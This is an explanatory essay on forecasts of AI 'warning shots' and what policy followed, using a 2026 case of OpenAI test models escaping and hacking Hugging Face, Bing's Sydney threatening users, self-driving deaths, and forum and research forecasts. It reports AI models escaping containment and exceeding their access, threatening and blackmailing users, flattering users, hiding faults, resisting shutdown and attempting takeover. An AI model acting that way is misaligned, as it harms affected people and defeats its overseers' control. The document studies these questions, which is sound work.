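# Predicted AI warning shots: what was forecast, what happened and what followed

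## What a warning shot is and how to check a prediction of one

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The immediate damage was limited. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that within days many people were calling the intrusion a "warning shot".

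In debates about AI, a warning shot is an alarming event, short of irreversible catastrophe, that gives people reason to take a larger AI danger seriously. People predicted such events long before 2026. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes years of warnings from researchers and policy analysts, which many people dismissed as hypothetical or alarmist. Some AI security experts concluded that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 partial meltdown at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Others expected that no incident would be enough. Both expectations can be checked against events if the terms are clear and the predictions are definite.

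### Warning shots, fire alarms and near misses

People disagree about how much harm the term "warning shot" implies. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a reference entry on an online forum of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for "a global catastrophe" that lowers existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse with no recovery) by making people worry more about future catastrophes. The entry calls any event that raises concern about such a risk a *warning sign*, even an outreach campaign or an unusually persuasive book.

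*What is a "warning shot"?*, an introductory explainer, uses a much broader definition: a dangerous event that sparks concern about risks from advanced AI. It notes that some people also count any AI-caused event that inspires concern. The EA Forum entry says that writers often use "warning shot" and "fire alarm" as synonyms for "warning sign", and cites posts by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) and Peter McCluskey (2021) as examples.

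The strict definition would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion, Three Mile Island and nearly all of the twelve cases from the history of other technologies in AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023). The COVID-19 pandemic, which the report lists under the hypothesis that the virus leaked from a laboratory, is the only one of the twelve that did harm on a global scale. AI Impacts found no significant policy change in that case. The news of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997 hurt nobody, but AI Impacts links it to a surge of European opposition to genetically modified organisms that ended in a de facto moratorium. These cases show that the size of a policy response need not match the harm done. Twelve hand-picked cases are little evidence of how often that happens, though, and AI Impacts is less sure of the ones it did not study in depth.

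The EA Forum definition has a second drawback, which matters more for checking predictions. Under it, an event counts as a warning shot only if it has raised concern and lowered risk, so "warning shots work" is true by definition and "the warning shot will go unheeded" is a contradiction. The definition given at the start leaves open whether anyone acts.

*Fire alarm* is a narrower idea. AI Impacts takes its definition from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which a fire alarm creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable". Knowledge is common when everyone has it and knows that the others have it too. Suppose every minister in a cabinet has privately read the same frightening report, but each believes the others would laugh at a proposal to act on it. They all know about the danger, but there has been no fire alarm. A public event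 can be one, because each minister sees it and knows that the others have seen it.

A *near miss* is an event that did little harm but could easily have done a great deal. Booth points out that the Hugging Face intrusion would have been far worse inside a hospital or a power grid. A near miss that stays inside a company doesn't warn anyone outside it. One OpenAI employee told Booth that the intrusion looked like a big warning shot from the outside, but that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified, which implies there were milder cases.

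### How an event turns into a policy, or doesn't

Political scientists have worked on this problem since well before anyone worried about AI agents. The usual starting point is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which grew out of interviews with people who worked on US health care and transport policy. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise its model as three streams of activity:

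- The **problem stream** holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. They reach officials through statistics, through feedback on existing programmes, and sometimes through a sudden event.
- The **policy stream** holds the proposals that people put forward as solutions.
- The **politics stream** holds the party make-up of the government, the preferences of interest groups, and the national mood as politicians perceive it.

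The three streams run largely independently of one another. A new law becomes likely only when somebody joins all three, and the period in which that is possible is called a *policy window*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe these windows as often fleeting, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many open but most close before anyone can use them. Attention tends to shift abruptly to the next problem before officials have had time to consider options from scratch, so a usable solution may have to exist before the event.

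An AI incident mainly affects the problem stream. Anyone who predicts that governments will act after an incident therefore also assumes, usually without saying so, that a proposal will be ready and the politics will be favourable.

Kingdon called the sudden event a *focusing event*. He used the term broadly, for crises and disasters but also for a policymaker's personal experience or a symbol that catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for rising medical costs. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. He defined a *potential* focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls on a particular place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. Because the possibility of future harm is enough, this definition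 includes near misses, which the EA Forum's definition excludes.

The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, calls the theory "entirely retrodictive": an observer has to see an event's effects before judging how focal it was. Birkland's earlier work had suggested that events teach officials about the "real" problem. In the 2019 paper, a conference draft, Birkland calls this incomplete at best, because large events become symbols, and the people arguing over policy give them whatever meaning suits their goals. This has already happened with the Hugging Face intrusion. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object that talk of "rogue" agents draws investigators away from the decisions of OpenAI's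 management.

According to Birkland, events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend. DeLeo and colleagues cite the *Exxon Valdez* as an example of breaking a deadlock. The tanker spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990 after a long stalemate over oil-spill legislation. Their counterexample is school shootings, which repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because on a bitterly contested issue the increased attention leads each side to flood the debate with its own version of the problem. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that windows for policy change open as experience of a problem accumulates, and that one-off events tend not to open them. Their own study of COVID-19 found that the pandemic had profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media but had not yet, in early 2021, produced much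 learning that would carry over to similar hazards. Heavy coverage of an AI incident is therefore weak evidence that a law will follow.

### Two claims in one prediction

"It will take a disaster before anyone regulates this" sounds like one claim. A usable version of it contains two. The first is that some trigger, T, will occur. The second is that some response, R, will follow if it does. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the two parts:

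P(T and then R) = P(T) × P(R given T)

Two forecasters can give the same probability for "an incident and then a law" for different reasons. The first thinks an incident is likely but governments are slow to act, and puts T at 0.6 and R given T at 0.3. The second thinks an incident is unlikely but would shock governments into acting, and puts T at 0.2 and R given T at 0.9. Both products are 0.18, so the forecasters appear to agree. But if the incident happens, the first will put the chance of action at 30% and the second at 90%.

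Splitting the forecast also shows what each outcome can teach.

| Outcome | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| T occurs, R follows | 18% | 18% |
| T occurs, R does not follow | 42% | 2% |
| T does not occur | 40% | 80% |

If the incident happens and nothing follows, the first forecaster deserves much more trust next time, having given that outcome 21 times the probability that the second did. If the incident never happens, the evidence favours the second by two to one, but their real disagreement, over how governments behave, remains untested. If the incident happens and the law follows, as in the top row, the result cannot separate the two forecasters, because the first was three times as confident about the trigger and the second was three times as confident about the response. Scoring the trigger and the response separately shows which forecaster did better on each.

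Most predictions also leave out the chance of R *without* T. If a legislature would have a 30% chance of passing an AI law without an incident, a forecaster who gives it a 30% chance after one is predicting that the incident will not change the law's chances.

### The checking procedure

Five things need to be on record for each prediction.

1. **The date and exact wording.** A paraphrase written after the event tends to drift towards what happened.
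2. **Whether T occurred.** This depends partly on disclosure. According to Booth, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act oblige large AI companies to report a critical safety incident only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy property worth over $1 billion. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the July intrusion. A trigger missing from the public record may still have happened.
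3. **The delay between T and any response.** Birkland's earlier work looked for effects in the two years after an event, though the 2019 paper allows that some play out over much longer. A strict two-year cut-off would lose real cases: AI Impacts dates the exposure of the Willowbrook study, in which researchers deliberately infected mentally ill children with hepatitis, to 1971, and counts it among the causes of the US National Research Act of 1974. For the Hugging Face intrusion the two years run until July 2028, so any verdict that "no law followed" is provisional until then.
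4. **The level of the response,** on the scale below.
5. **Evidence that T caused R.** A response that comes after an event need not come from it.

| Response level | What governments or companies did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Statements, hearings or investigations |
| 2 | Voluntary commitments or company changes |
| 3 | Binding orders, or enforcement under existing law |
| 4 | A new statute |

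Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries into the Hugging Face intrusion by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, all of which are level 1. A bill that has been introduced but not passed is also level 1, since it binds nobody. Hugging Face, the victim, put stricter admission controls on its own computing clusters, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which is a level 2 response. Kahn and Forlini describe a level 3 response from June 2026, when the US government temporarily imposed export controls on two models from Anthropic, another leading AI developer, after Amazon found a way around one model's safeguards. The Oil Pollution Act is level 4. One event can produce responses at several levels, and the highest level reached is the one to compare with the prediction.

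The scale measures how binding a response is, not how much good it does. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing institutions. A level 2 change to how a company isolates its test systems might prevent more harm than a level 4 statute that nobody enforces. The scale also doesn't show whether a response tightened or loosened the rules. A prediction of tighter rules failed if the incident produced looser ones, whatever their level.

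Causation is the hardest of the five items to establish. It helps to know whether a proposal had stalled before the event and advanced after it, whether its backers cited the event, and whether anything else changed at the same time. Comparing countries also helps. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, while Germany decided to close its reactors permanently. The accident contributed to both decisions, so it cannot by itself explain why they differed.

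### Three common errors

A vague trigger is the worst flaw in a prediction, because it makes the prediction impossible to fail. Take "a Three Mile Island for AI". AI Impacts grades the harm from the real accident as too small to measure, so the phrase could mean a frightening failure that injured hardly anyone, and the Hugging Face intrusion would qualify. But many people remember Three Mile Island for its aftermath, since no new US nuclear plant began construction for decades. If the phrase means an accident that stops an industry, the trigger already includes the response, and any incident that changes nothing can be dismissed as not the Three Mile Island. The remedy is to name, before looking at the outcome, one event that would count and one that would not.

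The original accident also illustrates the second error, crediting an event with a response that was already under way. By the time of the meltdown in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had existed for four years and utilities had cancelled many planned plants. AI Impacts concludes that the accident reinforced safety regulation that was already increasing.

The AI Kill Switch Act raises the same problem. The bill would require large AI developers to keep the technical means to shut down their most powerful systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the intrusion. That timing doesn't show that the bill was a reaction, because Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated July 13, before Hugging Face had told the public anything. The announcement from the Office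 of Rep. Ted Lieu also includes an endorsement that praises the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

Such a bill still belongs in the record, because on Kingdon's model an event needs a ready-made draft to have an effect. The July date rules out the public disclosures as the reason anyone wrote the bill, but they could still be the reason Congress passes it. That is roughly how oil-spill legislation came to pass after the *Exxon Valdez*.

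The third error is to remember only the predictions that came true. A week after OpenAI's admission, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. Both statements may well be right, but they were made after the event, and neither includes a count of the forecasts that missed. Suppose forty people each name a different AI incident, and each incident has a one-in-ten chance of happening within five years. About four of them will happen. An article that quotes only those four forecasters makes the field look prophetic, even though its hit rate was about 10%. Pessimists about governments can make the same error by quoting every incident that officials ignored and leaving out the export controls of June 2026.

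## Forecasts of whether anyone would react

The people who first argued about AI warning shots disagreed about whether any event could convince doubters, and whether people who were convinced would then act. Their forecasts seldom named a law, a country or a date, which makes them hard to score, but most contain at least one claim that later events have tested.

### The alarm that would never ring

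In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reply to people who thought it was too early to work on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Yudkowsky argued that these people were in practice waiting for some unspecified event after which everyone would know it was time to start, and that no such event would come.

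The argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. In Yudkowsky's account, five of eight groups of three didn't report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. People don't want to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm ends this by letting people leave without embarrassment, even though most alarms are false and an alarm is therefore weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door.

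Yudkowsky gave two main reasons why no AI development would have the same effect. The first is that experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming even when they are about to make it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and oversaw one three years later. The second is that the evidence, which Yudkowsky compared to smoke, "is always going to be arguable", because people can explain any milestone away once a machine has passed it. The computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 partly showed that chess needed less general intelligence than people had assumed. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go more seriously, but admitted that anyone could make the same argument about Go.

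The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) from MIRI, the research institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, included his prediction that, in the best case, people who waited would act too late to help much. In the average case, he predicted, they would not act until it was essentially over.

An event would refute Yudkowsky's claim if it let people say openly that AGI was near, knowing that everyone else had concluded the same, while there was still time to act. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* suggests that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have served this purpose if people had agreed beforehand on what it would mean, but they had not. Machines had already mastered chess and Go without any general agreement that AGI was imminent, and in 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard too. The record on capability milestones therefore supports Yudkowsky's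 claim.

Yudkowsky's forecast is hard to disprove, though, because he allowed that the signs might become blatant enough for people to speak up "very soon before the end". If a fire alarm did seem to ring, a defender of the essay could reply that the end must be close, and nobody could check that in time. The essay is also about signs that AGI is near, whereas most later writers on warning shots are concerned with accidents. The point about embarrassment applies to accidents too, but the stories about Wright and Fermi don't, because an intrusion into a company has a victim and leaves logs that investigators can read, whatever it implies about when AGI will arrive.

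### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, criticized Yudkowsky's metaphor, pointing out that real fire alarms often fail to do what he credits them with (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. Grace suspects that alarms work mainly by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or signalling that someone in authority expects people to leave the building.

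Grace then looked for fire alarms in the history of other dangers and found hardly any. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have prompted several national bans on ozone-destroying chemicals, but only because a few worried people had already been investigating. The 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA came after a few biologists had raised concerns, and other scientists opposed them to the end. Even after the bombing of Hiroshima, Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

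Grace expects people to act on AI the way they usually act, as evidence accumulates, discussion grows and a few people accept looking foolish early. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. The forecast would look wrong if public incidents kept happening and concern didn't grow.

The history is a quick sketch, as Grace more or less admits, and it leans towards dangers that people eventually addressed. Yudkowsky could reasonably accept every one of Grace's cases and still expect disaster, because the two really disagree about whether concern will grow as fast as the technology.

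Remarks from July 2026 fit Grace's picture better, because neither of the two experts quoted described one event that changed everyone's mind at once. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face intrusion might not bring regulation by itself, but that US regulators had by then had several "wake-up moments". Peter Wallich, a former official at the UK government's AI Security Institute, said that until recently people had frequently dismissed such warnings as science fiction. These are only two people's impressions, given a day after OpenAI's admission.

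Grace points out that people build fire alarms. They decide before any fire how much smoke should empty the building, so anyone who leaves when the alarm sounds is following a rule and needn't look afraid. An individual can do the same by announcing in advance, "I'm not worried about this smoke, but I'll leave if the alarm goes off." Companies and governments can apply this idea to AI through if-then commitments, in which they promise to take a specified protective step if they observe a specified capability or event.

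### Smaller failures first

*What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first appearance in the AI safety literature to a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected AI systems to fail badly from time to time before any irreversible catastrophe. For example, an automated company might take its investors' money and run, or an automated law enforcement system might start seizing resources and resist being switched off.

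Christiano's essay is gloomier than his frequent citation as the optimist in this debate suggests. He argues that society might not manage a response "until we have a clear warning shot", because precautions would be expensive and the size of the danger hard to pin down. That warning shot might never come. If engineers are good at fixing small failures, they may remove the medium-sized ones too, leaving only the systems that behave well until they can no longer be stopped. A long period without visible failures would then be consistent with either safe AI or AI that had learned to hide its faults.

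The more hopeful forecast came from four researchers, including Christiano, whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019. They thought the problem would probably be solved without a special effort. AI Impacts' *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* traces their optimism to a shared belief that AGI would arrive gradually, so people would fix problems as they found them. Rohin Shah, another of the four, put the chance that AI would avoid causing an existential catastrophe without extra intervention at around 90%, mostly because Shah expected warning signs "that the ML [machine learning] community won't ignore". If AI advanced in a sudden jump instead, Shah put the chance of doom at 70%, with far more uncertainty.

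The economist Robin Hanson argued that if enthusiasts kept predicting doom and it kept failing to arrive, the public would learn to disbelieve arguments about AI risk. On that view, too many early alarms could undermine the reaction to a real one.

Shah was forecasting what researchers would do, not legislatures, and he said the forecast could fail if researchers applied a "bandaid fix" without addressing the cause. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accuse AI companies of doing this in *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When a model misbehaves, they write, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, which persisted in August 2025, months after high-profile cases of psychosis and suicide. Developers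 had noticed the problem, as Shah expected, but had not fixed it, although one persistent fault is weak evidence about how they handle others.

Christiano also named evidence that would make him more worried. According to Bergal (2019), who interviewed him with colleagues, it concerns whether future AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight. Shah's summary adds a more specific example of an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to turn on its operators, then tries and fails.

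### How many sceptics does it have to convince?

In March 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked readers of an AI forum what the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios were. To count as a warning shot, an event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people who were sceptical or dismissive of existential risk from AI at the time. An example would be an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that escapes, tries to conquer the world and gets only as far as North Korea.

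Kokotajlo doubted that anything like this would happen. He thought only a narrow range of ability lay between systems too weak to frighten anyone and systems too clever to fail, and that a system in that range would probably realise this and wait. He thought the most likely exception was an AI with little to gain from waiting, which might gamble on a 1% chance of success. He put the probability of such a scenario at about 5%.

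Readers suggested odder possibilities. A system that didn't understand that it ran on a physical machine might wreck its own data centre halfway through a takeover. Another, whose goals covered only the next hour, might hack a nuclear missile and aim it at itself. Kokotajlo put the chance of something like the missile scenario below 1%.

One respondent objected that the threshold was too high. If a warning shot must convince half of all sceptics, even COVID-19 probably wouldn't count as one for worse pandemics, and perhaps no existential risk would ever produce one again. By a more ordinary standard, the respondent expected many warning shots, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening and manipulating users, and AI soldiers deserting. Kokotajlo agreed that events convincing 10% of sceptics were worth considering, and that a series of smaller incidents might have the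 same effect as one large one.

Another reader objected to measuring belief, because a researcher frightened of AGI may decide to build it first, confident of avoiding the failure that caused the fright. This reader's test was whether half of the researchers advancing AI's capabilities would stop for six months or more. No AI incident up to the end of 2026 has come close to causing such a pause.

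The Hugging Face intrusion counts against Kokotajlo's view that the range between harmless and unstoppable AI is narrow. OpenAI's models did something that frightened politicians and security experts while lacking anything like the ability to take over a country, so the range was wide enough for at least one such failure. This doesn't show that half the sceptics changed their minds, and a single incident was never likely to persuade that many.

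### What sceptics said would move them

Three years after Kokotajlo's question, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, put a version of it to sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 people in two camps. One camp was made up of AI experts worried about catastrophe, and the other mainly of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, who were not worried. The two camps debated and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. Neither camp moved much towards the other. By the end, the worried camp's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

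The most informative question was whether an independent evaluation group would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If the group concluded that it could, the sceptics said, their estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. A series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would raise it only to 0.25%.

These numbers look like stubbornness, but the first is a large update. Bayes' rule gives the size:

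odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Going from 0.1% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 10, so the sceptics were treating a finding of self-replication as ten times more probable in a world headed for AI catastrophe than in one that was not. For the deadly incidents, the ratio is only about 2.5. This may be partly because the definition also includes incidents that cause $10 billion of damage without killing anyone. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did roughly that much damage without any AI.

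A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance now, and would give it 1% after the finding, cannot consistently think the finding more than 10% likely. The present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates with and without the finding, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Sceptics are therefore inconsistent if they expect an event to happen and also say it would greatly raise their estimate. If the forecaster gives the finding a 5% chance, the estimate of catastrophe should fall to about 0.05% if 2030 arrives without the finding.

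The study measured people's predictions of what they would believe, which may be wrong, and its 22 participants cannot represent policymakers. Even a legislator who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% could reasonably vote for strict rules, so a government might respond long before most sceptics are convinced.

### Sydney

The prediction that AI assistants would threaten their users came true in February 2023. Microsoft had given a limited group of people access to a chatbot, internally named Sydney, in its search engine Bing. In one long conversation it urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. In another it told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail and threaten him.

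Microsoft responded within days by capping the length of conversations, a level 2 response. No government order or statute traces back to Sydney. AI did get more political attention that year, and in October President Biden issued an executive order that required leading developers to share safety-test information with the government. But by then ChatGPT had become a mass product and OpenAI had released GPT-4, so Sydney was at most one of several developments behind that attention. The Trump administration later rescinded the order.

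In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew a general lesson from the episode, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By Gwern's definition, nothing bad happens in a warning shot, or people would call it a disaster. They therefore see a failed attempt, and failed attempts look clumsy. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them, because the child can't do it and will almost certainly grow up to be decent. Sydney's threats were funny because it couldn't carry them out either, but nobody had grounds to assume that it would turn out to be decent.

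People can interpret a near miss as luck or as evidence that safeguards work. Cold War false alarms convince some people that the world was lucky, but others point out that no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945 and conclude that the system worked. Gwern argued that investigators of industrial accidents often find a string of earlier faults that staff had learned to live with because nothing had come of them. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing at Microsoft, treated Sydney's behaviour as a bug to patch. Other people turned it into songs and memes, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

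Gwern was right that an event is a warning only if people interpret it as one, which is also why Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events. But there could still be warning shots, because many people can draw the same conclusion from the same event. The circularity also disappears when sceptics say beforehand what event would convince them, as the superforecasters did. A near miss that officials across the political spectrum treated as a serious danger would be evidence against Gwern's view.

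The first reactions to the Hugging Face intrusion were mixed, as Gwern would expect. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for safety, told Kahn and Forlini that it should be a wake-up call about losing control of AI. Jake Williams, a cybersecurity researcher, strongly suspected an ordinary control failure in OpenAI's testing lab and drew a lesson about trusting OpenAI with data. Unlike with Sydney, hardly anyone found it funny. The activist Holly Elmore has since attacked the hope of being rescued by a warning shot in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*.

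### Anthropic's eighteen months

On October 31, 2024, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months. It argued that time to prevent risks was running out, and that delay could lead to hasty, badly designed rules. Anthropic cited the speed of progress, noting that the best models had gone from solving about 2% of the real software problems on one test to 49% in a year.

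Anthropic's appeal included a forecast that by about the end of April 2026 it would be too late to get ahead of the danger. Some governments acted in that time. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both are level 4 responses, and both came before the Hugging Face intrusion. The European Union had already passed its AI Act when Anthropic wrote. Congress passed no comparable federal law, and Kahn and Forlini wrote in July 2026 that most governments had still balked at mandatory safeguards.

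The timing of the danger was close to what Anthropic had suggested. In April 2026, the month the forecast period ended, the hacking abilities of a model called Mythos alarmed US security officials, and the intrusion followed in July. But Mythos was Anthropic's own model, so the company had some control over whether its forecast came true. It also has a commercial stake in the rules it asks for. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. These concerns don't make the forecast wrong, but they give officials a reason to discount the company's next one.

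### Waiting for a Three Mile Island

People often repeat the forecast that only an accident will force governments to regulate AI, but they mostly report it second-hand. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI-driven attack on a nuclear power station could change public attitudes at once, and proposed calling it an "AI Chernobyl". In a 2025 podcast interview, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a conversation with the head of a leading AI company who thought governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Russell did not name the executive, so nobody can ask what the prediction meant or hold the executive to it. Kahn and Forlini report a "Three Mile Island for AI" version of the forecast, also from unnamed experts.

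The two comparisons imply that very different levels of harm would trigger a reaction. Unlike Three Mile Island, Chernobyl killed dozens of people within months and forced the evacuation of whole towns. The Hugging Face intrusion did far less harm than Chernobyl.

California and New York passed AI laws without a disaster, and the US government imposed its June 2026 export controls without one, though it lifted them two weeks later. Forecasts that *only* a disaster will bring regulation are therefore already partly wrong, whatever kind of disaster they specify. They could still be right if "regulation" means a comprehensive federal statute, but their supporters seldom say that it does.

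Yudkowsky and Soares think the strategy would fail even if the disaster came. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will involve a much weaker system and people will draw the wrong lesson from it. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might argue that they needed to build a better AI for pandemic defence as fast as possible.

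Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 text also contains a forecast that failed within a year. They described the response to earlier warning signs as "a collective shrug" and wrote that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". In July 2026 such an attempt made international news and set off several official inquiries. They also predicted that humanity might respond minimally or in a way that backfired, and inquiries alone don't refute that.

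They do allow for one route from a minor disaster to a major policy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an excuse. An AI accident could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in several governments had prepared for it. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later forum post, also argues for planning, on the grounds that the assumption that no meaningful warning would come looks weaker than it did and almost nobody is working on what to do when one arrives. At least one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, was already in draft when the Hugging Face intrusion became public.

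## Deaths involving self-driving cars and chatbots

Self-driving cars offer a clearer test of these forecasts than AGI does, because hardly anyone doubted that someone would be killed, though people disagreed about what would happen next. "There is no question that someone is going to die in this technology," the roboticist Missy Cummings told a US Senate committee in March 2016, in testimony quoted in HotHardware's *Tech Experts State The Obvious*.

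### What people expected from the first death

In June 2016 Christopher Hart, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, gave a speech about self-driving cars. Afterwards someone asked whether the first fatal crash might end the whole enterprise. Hart replied that it would get a lot of attention and that there would certainly be fatal crashes. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that one had already happened. Seven weeks earlier Joshua Brown had died in Florida when his Tesla, running its Autopilot driver-assistance software, hit a truck crossing the road. The Florida Highway Patrol blamed the truck driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, concluded that Brown was also at fault for not watching the road. The AI researcher Subbarao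 Kambhampati later told MIT Technology Review that he had expected more of a backlash.

The best dated forecast of a crackdown is in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017), published six months before a self-driving car first killed a pedestrian. It warned that the public might overreact to accidents, because heavy coverage would make the risk feel greater than it was and because people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Shariff and colleagues expected the first pedestrian death to cause a larger reaction than Brown's death had, since a bystander is harder to blame than a driver who is supposed to be supervising. They thought an overreaction could scare off buyers, produce ruinous lawsuits, or "provoke politicians to enact suffocating restrictions".

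The forecast is hard to prove wrong because it says only "could" and gives no probability. Many writers on AI warning shots want an accident to lead to stricter rules, but these three psychologists and computer scientists hoped their forecast was wrong, because they feared that stricter rules would delay a technology that might save lives. They recommended that politicians who felt they had to act offer "fear placebos", meaning visible, cheap gestures that calm people without slowing the technology down.

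An August 2016 article in The Conversation made a more optimistic forecast, that a death would lead to a fix and the technology would carry on. It compared Brown's death to the deaths of children struck by early airbags. Warnings about where to seat children cut those deaths by 96% between 1996 and 2001, while the number of cars with airbags grew fivefold.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel. Axios' *Uber crash could put brakes on self-driving cars* (2018) said everyone in and out of the industry had known such a crash would eventually happen.

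Uber stopped testing in all four of its test cities the next day, a level 2 response. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended the company's permission to test in the state, a level 3 response. This was a sharp reversal for Ducey, who on March 1 had signed an order expressly allowing cars with nobody behind the wheel, as Consumer Watchdog pointed out. The suspension applied only to Uber. Waymo, Google's sister company, kept driving in Arizona and opened a commercial robotaxi service in the Phoenix suburbs that December.

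The Uber crash did not lead to a national crackdown on self-driving cars. Safe Home Alabama's *Self-Driving Cars Keep Rolling Despite Uber Crash* had predicted this within days, citing former US officials and some safety advocates. Both parties had supported lighter rules since the Obama years and the Trump administration disliked regulation, so a federal crackdown was never likely. These forecasters did better than the psychologists, probably because they considered politics as well as public fear.

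The only federal bill under consideration, the AV START Act, would have loosened the rules by letting companies sell tens of thousands of cars a year that did not meet existing safety standards and by limiting what states could require. The House had passed a similar bill in September 2017. MIT Technology Review predicted that the crash would probably slow the Senate's version. The bill never reached a vote and expired with that Congress at the start of 2019. Several Democratic senators were already blocking it before Herzberg's death. The crash gave them another argument, and perhaps more resolve, but it is hard to say how much that mattered.

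The investigation took twenty months. Hackaday (2018) highlighted an early finding that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. In November 2019 the NTSB concluded that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, that Uber had managed its safety risks badly, and that Arizona had provided too little oversight. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, but NHTSA kept the assessments voluntary.

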